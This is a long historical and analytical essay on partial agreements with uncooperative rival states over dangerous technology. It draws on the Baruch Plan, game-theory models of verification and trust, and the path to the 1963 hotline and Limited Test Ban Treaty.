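# Partial agreements with uncooperative rival states on dangerous technology

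## What partial cooperation with a rival means

The Baruch Plan was a United States proposal to put all atomic energy worldwide under a single international authority. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, ten months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No other country yet had the weapon. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the proposal as the first attempt by diplomats at worldwide control of a scientific discovery. The Soviet Union refused the plan and, with no agreement in place, tested its own bomb in August 1949.

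A government that meets such a refusal can hold out for the full agreement, give up on diplomacy and rely on its own strength, or ask for less. It might ask for a line for emergency messages, a ban on one kind of test, a cap on one kind of weapon, or a restraint on exports. Each of these would be a partial agreement, meaning a commitment that covers only some of the activities, weapons or risks of a technology. The choice can arise with any technology control, meaning any restriction on building, testing, deploying, using or exporting a technology. The atomic talks of 1946 are a good place to begin because the United States asked for something close to the fullest agreement possible.

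### The full request and its refusal

Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security", starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Its staff could freely enter any member's territory, and only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Violators would face penalties fixed in advance. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which can normally veto the Council's decisions, could not veto these penalties. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the whole system was working. Baruch rejected a treaty "merely outlawing" the bomb, arguing that earlier renunciations without guarantees had failed.

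Baruch added the penalties himself. According to OSTI, the technical information office of the US Energy Department, the State Department plan he built on omitted any mention of enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Time magazine reported that delegates who applauded the speech called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the same elements in the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and a committee would work out methods of supervision. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before there was an agreed way to check on the Soviet Union. Baruch's order was no easier for Moscow to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021),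 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could still have quit and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

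The Soviet Union objected to nearly everything in the Baruch Plan. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", held that inspection was irreconcilable with sovereignty, and defended the veto throughout. One reason was that Stalin had already decided to build the bomb. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Soviets also feared that inspectors would locate the plants and mines that an American first strike would need to hit.

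On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based largely on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote settled nothing, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

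### Whether a smaller request would have done better

Wu thinks American officials were partly to blame for the failure, because they worked out what an effective control system would need but gave very little thought to what Moscow could accept. She suggests they could instead have found the minimum each side required and built on what those requirements had in common. Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They judge the failure "overdetermined" by obstacles that better diplomacy would not have removed: Stalin wanted the bomb, many American officials wanted to keep it, and Moscow would have seen any monitoring open enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat.

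The Soviet record offers some support for each view. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. Soviet negotiators later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, though the majority on the Commission found the offer inadequate. On the other side, Gromyko had said in July 1946 that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Production quotas, a more modest step than international ownership, came up in 1948, but the Soviet delegation had instructions to treat them as useless without a ban on the weapon.

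Moscow gave up little in these years by accepting the creation of the Commission and a unanimous UN resolution on reducing armaments that used much of the Soviet wording. Washington did not always bargain in earnest either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 it was negotiating only for propaganda. A telegram of 26 June in the files of the U.S. State Department (1946) recommends offering to discuss every kind of weapon, on condition of unhampered inspection, partly because a refusal would expose Soviet "pretensions". The telegram adds that the offer should be sincere, but a government risks little by making a very large offer that it expects the other side to refuse.

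This counts against the idea that a better-drafted treaty would have persuaded Stalin not to build the bomb. It is much weaker evidence about how the Soviet Union would have responded to requests that left its bomb programme alone and kept foreigners off Soviet soil. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 was one such request.

Proceeding by stages was not new in 1963. The UN resolution that created the Commission called for it to work by "separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. Baruch kept the stages but wanted states to adopt the authority's complete charter first, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept the final arrangement before taking the first step. Staged engagement means seeking small steps in sequence, without first agreeing on the final arrangement, and judging each step by how the other side kept the last.

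### Which rivals count as uncooperative

An uncooperative rival is a state that can build or supply a dangerous technology and refuses a full agreement to control it. The term describes the state's bargaining position, not its character, so Soviet officials could have applied it to the United States, which had the bomb and refused Gromyko's proposal to ban it.

Control can fail because a government cannot comply, refuses to comply, or signs an agreement and then cheats. A government that cannot comply may sign an export ban in good faith but lack the customs officers to enforce it, or it may lack the money to dismantle a stockpile. Money and technical help may be enough in these cases. A government that refuses judges that it is safer or stronger without the agreement, so it needs a different offer, or worse prospects if it keeps refusing. Partners can protect themselves against cheating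 by making detection likely and by designing the agreement so that they can survive a breach. The three cases are hard to tell apart from outside, partly because a government that cheats has good reason to claim that it cannot comply.

Baruch's problem was a government that would not sign, but he spent much of his effort on preventing cheating, listing penalties and attacking the veto. Stiffer penalties made signing less attractive.

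### Five kinds of partial agreement

Partial agreements fall into five kinds, according to what the parties promise.

- Communication: the governments set up a channel and agree what it is for, as with the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963.
- Conduct: they agree how their forces will behave, as in the American and Soviet rules of 1972 for warships that meet at sea.
- Testing: they give up some or all trials of a weapon, as in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
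- Quantity: they cap the number of weapons or the amount of material each may hold, as in the limits of 1972 on American and Soviet missiles.
- Transfer to third parties: they promise not to supply others, as China did in the 1990s for certain missiles.

A cap can be zero, as when states renounce biological weapons but keep their nuclear ones, and a single treaty may combine several kinds of agreement. These kinds differ considerably in what they require of a rival. A hotline leaves both arsenals unchanged, while a cap may stop a programme that generals and manufacturers have been relying on. They also differ in how easily an outsider can detect a breach. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and a captain knows at once when another ship has cut across his bow, but missile parts can be shipped in an ordinary container.

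Partial agreements overlap with confidence-building measures, which are steps that inform or reassure the other side without limiting what either may own. The hotline and most agreements on conduct are both. A cap on missiles is a partial agreement but not a confidence-building measure, because it limits possession. An invitation to foreign observers may build confidence, but it isn't an agreement if the host has promised nothing and can withdraw it next year.

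Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to hold back without any promise in return. Truman would have exercised it if he had called off the atomic test at Bikini atoll in July 1946 and asked Stalin for nothing. The United States carried out the test less than a month after Baruch's speech, and Wu thinks it may have made American pledges harder to believe. Unilateral restraint is attractive because it needs no negotiation, but it leaves the rival free to carry on.

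Denial means keeping a technology from a rival without the rival's consent, through export controls and similar measures. In 1946, while offering international control, the United States also kept secret how to build the bomb and covertly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. It had one four years after Hiroshima, and Wu concludes that secrecy cannot be relied on once the world has seen that a technology works. Denial can still delay a rival, and a government may later relax it in exchange for a concession. A transfer agreement between two suppliers is also denial from the point of view of the country that goes without.

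### Checking, trading and shifting

Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps a commitment. Its most demanding form is on-site inspection, which a committee of the UN Commission defined in 1946 as "close and careful independent scrutiny of operations to detect possible evasions or violations". The committee had in mind auditing a plant's accounts, watching what entered and left it, and surveying the country from the ground and the air for undeclared plants. Finding undeclared plants was the hard part, because inspectors would have to search wherever they suspected one, rather than visit known reactors on a timetable. The Soviet proposals barely addressed such searches.

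A state can check some commitments from outside a rival's borders using its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, known as national technical means. These avoid the dispute over sovereignty that made the 1946 talks fail, but they work only for things that can be detected at a distance, such as explosions, missile silos and large construction sites. National technical means would have been little help with Baruch's plan, even if satellites had existed, because peaceful and military atomic work used much the same plants and materials. In any case, Zaidi and Dafoe record that many American officials were so sure of their country's lead that they opposed a programme for detecting Soviet tests.

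Linkage makes one concession depend on another in a different field, such as trade or territory. Wu reports an argument that Moscow might have given way on foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, though she adds that nobody can prove or disprove it. Linkage gives the two sides more to trade when they are stuck on one subject, but in this case the deal would have harmed other countries. A government can also use linkage as a threat by refusing to talk about weapons until its rival behaves better in another area. A quarrel over the second subject can then end an agreement on the first.

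Displacement is the shift of competition from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. Baruch raised the problem in his speech when he said that no country would give up a winning weapon without some guarantee against other weapons, and he named biological weapons and gas. His government also worried about conventional armies, because the Soviet Union had kept large forces after the war while the United States sent its soldiers home. Wu quotes the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's verdict that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". Even total control of atomic weapons was therefore partial, since it left other weapons and conventional forces unrestricted. A narrower agreement leaves more room for displacement, and its value depends on whether the competition that moves elsewhere becomes safer or more dangerous.

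### Two opposed criticisms

Critics make two main objections to partial agreements. Some say that they give a rival too much. During talks the rival gains time, respectability and sometimes money, and it may learn things it could not have found out otherwise, such as how few bombs the United States had in 1946. Meanwhile, the other states relax their own efforts because they believe the problem is under control. Other critics say that partial agreements achieve too little, because a rival signs only what it meant to do anyway, the competition moves to whatever the text leaves out, and signing uses up the political will for anything larger. Testing these criticisms requires asking what the rival got from an agreement that it could not have had otherwise, and what it stopped doing because of the agreement. Evidence against one criticism can easily support the other, since an agreement may have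 given a rival very little because it required very little in return.

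## Why a rival that refuses a full agreement might accept a part

The case for asking an uncooperative rival for less than a full agreement rests on five premises:

1. Some of the two sides' interests overlap.
2. They can separate the part they agree on from the rest.
3. Each can see whether the other is complying.
4. Keeping one step makes the next step likelier.
5. If the rival cheats, the loss is bounded.

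A rival has no reason to sign even a partial agreement unless its interests overlap with those of the government proposing it. Such an agreement may be worth having even if nothing follows it, so whether one step leads to another matters only to a government that wants a series of agreements.

### Interests that enemies share

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the argument its best-known form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They used "arms control" for any military cooperation between potential enemies and gave it three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it came, and to cut the cost of preparing for it. They saw reducing the number of weapons as at most a means to these ends. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, leaves open whether arms control would lower the level of armament at all.

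They started from the view that one side's loss in the Cold War was not always the other's gain, since both superpowers would lose a nuclear war that neither had wanted. If each feared a surprise attack, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, so removing that fear would make both safer. A government could want this and still want to beat its rival in every other respect.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states arm to improve their bargaining position but could save money by negotiating the same outcome. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Even a government that believes in military superiority should prefer to maintain it at the lowest possible cost.

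Sceptics reply that governments negotiate for advantage. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, cites President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, under which each superpower would have let the other photograph its territory from the air. The United States stood to gain a great deal of intelligence at a time when the Soviet Union depended on hiding its relative weakness, and a Soviet refusal would have given the United States a propaganda victory. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, doubts that hostile governments will ever limit the capabilities they consider essential to their political goals.

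The Open Skies example shows that one side's motives can be selfish, which Schelling and Halperin never denied. A deal requires only that both sides prefer it to no deal. The think tank's objection is more serious because it rules out most of what a government wants from a rival. The rival could still agree to give up capabilities it can manage without, but an agreement limited to those could be criticized for achieving too little.

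Rivals whose interests overlap must still agree on terms before they can enforce them, and Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the two problems interact. A government that cares a great deal about the future is easier to hold to an agreement because it has more to lose if the agreement collapses. But it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live under them for longer. A small agreement may escape this difficulty if it has one obvious form. Governments have little to haggle over when they set up a telephone line, whereas to cap missiles they must agree on a number, and any number will favour one side.

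### Choosing which part to separate

Before the Second World War, the great powers signed naval treaties in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 that limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding down spending on such ships for over a decade, although other arming continued. The same governments discussed limits on aircraft but did not agree on any. American officials ruled them out because nobody could distinguish the civilian aircraft industry from the military one.

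A simple model, the Prisoner's Dilemma, helps to show which parts of an agreement are worth separating. Each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the repeated version of this game because he was concerned about nuclear war. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he used computer tournaments and mathematics to argue that selfish players can sustain cooperation with no authority above them if the future matters enough to them. The best-known strategy in the tournaments, game theorist Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move.

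Tit for Tat depends on seeing the other player's last move, but governments often learn of a violation years later. Suppose a state gains nothing from each period of rivalry and g from each period of mutual restraint. It gains an extra t per period by cheating while the other side holds back. It values each period at a fraction d of the one before. The other side takes k periods to detect cheating and then ends the agreement for good.

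A state that complies receives g for ever, which is worth g/(1 − d). A cheat receives g + t for k periods and nothing afterwards, which is worth (g + t)(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

d^k ≥ t/(t + g).

The right-hand side depends only on the ratio of temptation to benefit. The table gives the longest tolerable delay in detection when d is 0.9.

| Agreement | Benefit g | Temptation t | t/(t + g) | Detection must come within |
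|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Part with a quarter of the benefit and an eighth of the temptation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| Part with a quarter of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Part with a quarter of the benefit and half of the temptation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 periods |

Shrinking an agreement makes it easier to keep only if the temptation to cheat falls faster than the benefit of cooperating. Cutting every term to a quarter therefore doesn't make the agreement more durable, and a badly chosen part can be harder to keep than the whole. Impatience also shortens the time available to detect cheating. If the discount factor d falls to 0.8, the full agreement needs detection within three periods instead of six.

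Coe and Vaynman's examples show how much the choice of part matters. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less between states that have a hundred each than between states that have none. But a narrower ban can be harder to check. Producing the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants, which are few, slow and hard to disguise. A state that already has the material could turn it into weapons quickly at any of many military bases, and could pass off its tests as work on ordinary explosives. A ban on only this last stage would therefore need more intrusive inspection than a ban on producing the material, even though it sounds more modest.

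### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In principle, a government can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, if this openness had no other drawback, two states could reach an agreement no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The injured side would learn of a violation at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

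Inspectors who check that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to expose cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason states so rarely limit their arms. Their explanation fits the Soviet fear in 1946 that inspectors would locate targets for an American attack.

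States can avoid the problem if they can check an agreement from outside. Battleships were enormous, took years to build and usually stood in open yards, so the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring guns. It opposed wider inspections, which would have revealed that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers worried that France, which relied on a British promise of protection, would see how little the promise was worth.

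Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons also ran his personal security. Meanwhile the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

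Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. This is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep permanent inspectors out, and the United States, which wanted Saddam gone, might not have been satisfied with his disarmament.

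Better-designed inspections can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles whose mobile launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than military strength.

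Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects combining monitoring with security to be harder for relatively small forces, such as those in South Asia. A state with a few dozen weapons can lose most of its deterrent if a rival learns where they are.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how far the technology itself determines what inspectors need to see, and consider two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, given what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. States need closer inspection to catch cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and close inspection reveals more about the inspected state when the technology is widely used.

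Partial agreements have the best prospects when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. Long-range rockets came to fit this description. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites, so when the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it demanded inspection of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the two kinds of rocket. Satellites improved in the same years that the rockets diverged, so this case doesn't show how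 much each contributed.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials complained that the Soviet Union might use inspectors for industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military objection.

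Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that are widely used, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, in a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons entered it in the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused but could find no way to prove that it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal enough about American satellites to create "an unacceptable risk". Deteriorating relations could also explain why the talks failed, but the two governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress.

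The theory covers 24 technologies, but the evidence is thinnest at the extremes, with only two cases in the most favourable group and five in the dead zone. One of the five, biotechnology, produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their theory because it had severe verification problems. A critic could answer that states signed it anyway, so poor prospects for verification don't always prevent an agreement, though they may make the agreement a bad one.

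Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession for technologies in the dead zone, where they expect AI to fall. Each side can then watch for the effects of a forbidden act without looking inside the other's factories, but it can respond only after the damage is done.

### How one step might lead to another

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start without an agreement, which he called "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step on its own and invites the other to respond. If the other does, the first side can risk a larger step. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. In a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's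 *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), he suggested, among other steps, giving up some foreign bases and turning the American early-warning system into one that worked in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

GRIT begins with unilateral restraint, but the restraint grows only if the rival reciprocates. Osgood hoped that this would correct the hostile picture each side had of the other. The danger is that a hostile rival can make friendly gestures too. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, studied arms control as part of an effort to tell "cooperative" opponents from "uncooperative" ones. This is possible only if the two kinds behave differently.

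The political scientist Andrew Kydd has a theory of when a gesture reassures a rival. In his theory, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, and an untrustworthy state prefers exploitation. A gesture reassures the other side if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take the risk it involves. The risk must be large enough to deter at least some untrustworthy states, but small enough that a trustworthy state will still take it.

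Suppose a government thinks there is a probability of 0.4 that its rival is trustworthy. A full agreement would gain it 1 if the rival complied and lose it 1 if the rival cheated. The expected value is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, so the government should refuse. It tries a small first step instead. A trustworthy rival always keeps it, and an untrustworthy one keeps it half the time. If the rival does keep it, the probability that the rival is trustworthy rises to

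0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57.

A full agreement is now worth 0.57 − 0.43, or 0.14. If the stakes of the first step are a tenth of the full agreement's, the whole plan has an expected value of 0.14 at the outset, with 0.04 coming from the first step and 0.10 from the chance of going on to the second. Signing everything at once has an expected value of −0.2.

If untrustworthy rivals always keep the first step, the probability that a rival is trustworthy stays at 0.4 after it complies, and the full agreement remains too risky. A step that requires no sacrifice from a rival is no evidence of whether it can be trusted, which is why promises of peaceful intentions carry so little weight. Such a step may still be useful. A working telephone line, for example, helps in a crisis whatever the other government intends.

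The example also assumes that an untrustworthy rival decides about each step separately. If it knows that a larger agreement will follow, it has a reason to behave well now and cheat later, when it would gain more. *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), by the economist Joel Watson, allows for this possibility. In its model, two partners who are unsure of each other decide together how high the stakes should be over time, and each can betray the other at any point. Watson finds an equilibrium in which they start with low stakes, and it is the only one that passes a demanding test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate along the way.

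How soon bad partners reveal themselves depends on the rules. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999) describes equilibria in which they do so quickly, unlike under the renegotiation test. Governments are usually closer to the renegotiation case, because they can rarely bind themselves or their successors to a timetable. A few kept promises may then be weaker evidence than the jump from 0.4 to 0.57 suggests.

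Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects, with a reservation about how often players cooperated. This is encouraging for the theory, although players in a laboratory lose very little by misjudging a partner.

The evidence also goes out of date when a government changes. Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, according to a summary by New Books Network, that leadership transitions and social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible. New leaders may want what their predecessors refused. By the same reasoning, a government's record of keeping promises may reveal little about its successor.

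### Limiting the loss if the rival cheats

The damage from cheating depends partly on how quickly the other side can catch up. A navy that discovered an illegal battleship under construction had years to respond. If a violation gives the cheater a decisive weapon within weeks, early detection may not help, and even a limited agreement can be very risky.

It also depends on whether the injured side responds to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington is usually unwilling to call out or act on them, because it wants to protect negotiations, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

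The repeated game assumed that detection always ends the agreement. Suppose instead that the cheat expects this to happen with probability q, and otherwise expects to go on cheating undisturbed. The condition for compliance becomes

q × d^k ≥ t/(t + g).

A q of 0.6 cuts the tolerable delay for the full agreement in the table from six periods to one. At 0.5 or below, a state gains by cheating even if the other side detects it after a single period. Better satellites can't make up for a government's reluctance to act on what they show. A small agreement may help, since a government has invested less political capital in it and can abandon it more easily. But a small violation is also easier to excuse, particularly if officials fear that a protest would spoil the next round of talks.

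Osgood's rule of starting with small, reversible steps limits the first loss but not the losses over a whole series, because the stakes rise as the rival's record improves. In the trust example, a rival that has honoured the first step still has a 43 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, and the second step puts ten times as much at risk.

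## The hotline and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had spent most of the previous five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. Less than seven weeks before the signing, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up the hotline, a direct line for urgent messages between their leaders.

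Public alarm about fallout, the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion, had made a test ban a political issue. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of a crew member. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that further tests would lose the United States its allies' support. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

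### The moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban, and their report encouraged President Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt if the others did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through final tests in September and October. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

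The moratorium covered underground tests as well as atmospheric ones, but it had no inspectors and relied only on each government's word. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he chose not to resume. Officials in Washington could not be sure that the Soviet Union was complying. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small Soviet test.

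On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union openly ended the moratorium by announcing that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been under pressure from his generals. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that Moscow was reacting to President Kennedy's military build-up and to the US lead in weapons development. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, after the third Soviet explosion, and the first took place on 15 September. He authorised atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as Bravo.

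### Earthquakes and inspectors

An explosion in the air produces a flash and a pressure wave, and the wind carries its debris abroad. American acoustic sensors detected the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost at once. A bomb exploded deep underground may be detectable only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. With the instruments of the time, analysts often couldn't tell a small explosion from a small earthquake unless someone visited the site.

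The Geneva scientists estimated that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not make clear who would staff the posts or how the monitoring organisation would decide when to send inspectors. Then, in January 1959, the White House's scientific advisers announced that new American tests had shown the problem was harder than the Geneva report suggested. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical discussion. Its doubts about the new figures were justified, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that the mistake did not become known for years.

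Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, also pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, so in theory a 100-kiloton test could look like one of half a kiloton. Critics doubted that anyone would dig such a cavity, which would need a volume of about a million cubic metres for a 10-kiloton bomb. But Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the United States would have to inspect every seismic event equivalent to half a kiloton or more to have a real chance of catching tests below five kilotons. That meant about 1,715 inspections a year, based on the mistaken earthquake figures.

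In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only the underground tests that monitors could reliably detect, roughly those above 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that all three governments suspend smaller tests during joint research on detection. Their leaders still had to agree on how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would allow. They were due to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

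The argument about numbers lasted three more years.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Later in early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

The figure of seven inspections comes from an encyclopedia article, *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. A misunderstanding may have contributed to the disagreement. Khrushchev said he had accepted inspections because an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and the American interpreter supported him.

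The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above the threshold, which implies about 100 of them a year. If a government held five secret tests in a year, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, 20 inspections would have about a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one test. The chance would fall to about 34 per cent with 8 inspections and about 14 per cent with 3. Intelligence about where to look could improve these odds. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in late 1959 that even a visit to the right area was very unlikely to find proof.

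Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted only enough inspections to make cheating risky. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought an imperfectly monitored ban was safer for the United States than no ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and conservatives in the Senate disagreed.

Khrushchev had reason to object to every inspection, even if he had no intention of cheating. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". He also thought they would be spies. Eisenhower had indeed hoped that inspections would place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. This was the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and a compromise between three and seven inspections would not have removed it.

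### From the missile crisis to the Moscow talks

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The crisis made both governments more interested in a test ban. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle, but talks in New York the next month broke down over how many to allow.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed more easily on communications. According to the official history reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), the Soviet Union proposed better links between heads of government in July 1962, but only as an inseparable part of its programme for general disarmament. In December the United States suggested measures to reduce the risk of war, including a communications link, and said governments could adopt them separately. Negotiators signed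 the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

The agreement provided for teleprinters rather than telephones. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Each side would write in its own language, give the other the machines needed to print its alphabet, and deliver incoming messages promptly to its own leader. The Soviet Union would pay for its American encoding equipment. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

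By then the test-ban talks had also revived. Khrushchev had accepted an April proposal from the United States and Britain to send senior envoys to Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association. In late May, 34 US senators proposed a resolution calling for a partial ban, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a speech on 10 June, *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced the Moscow talks and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

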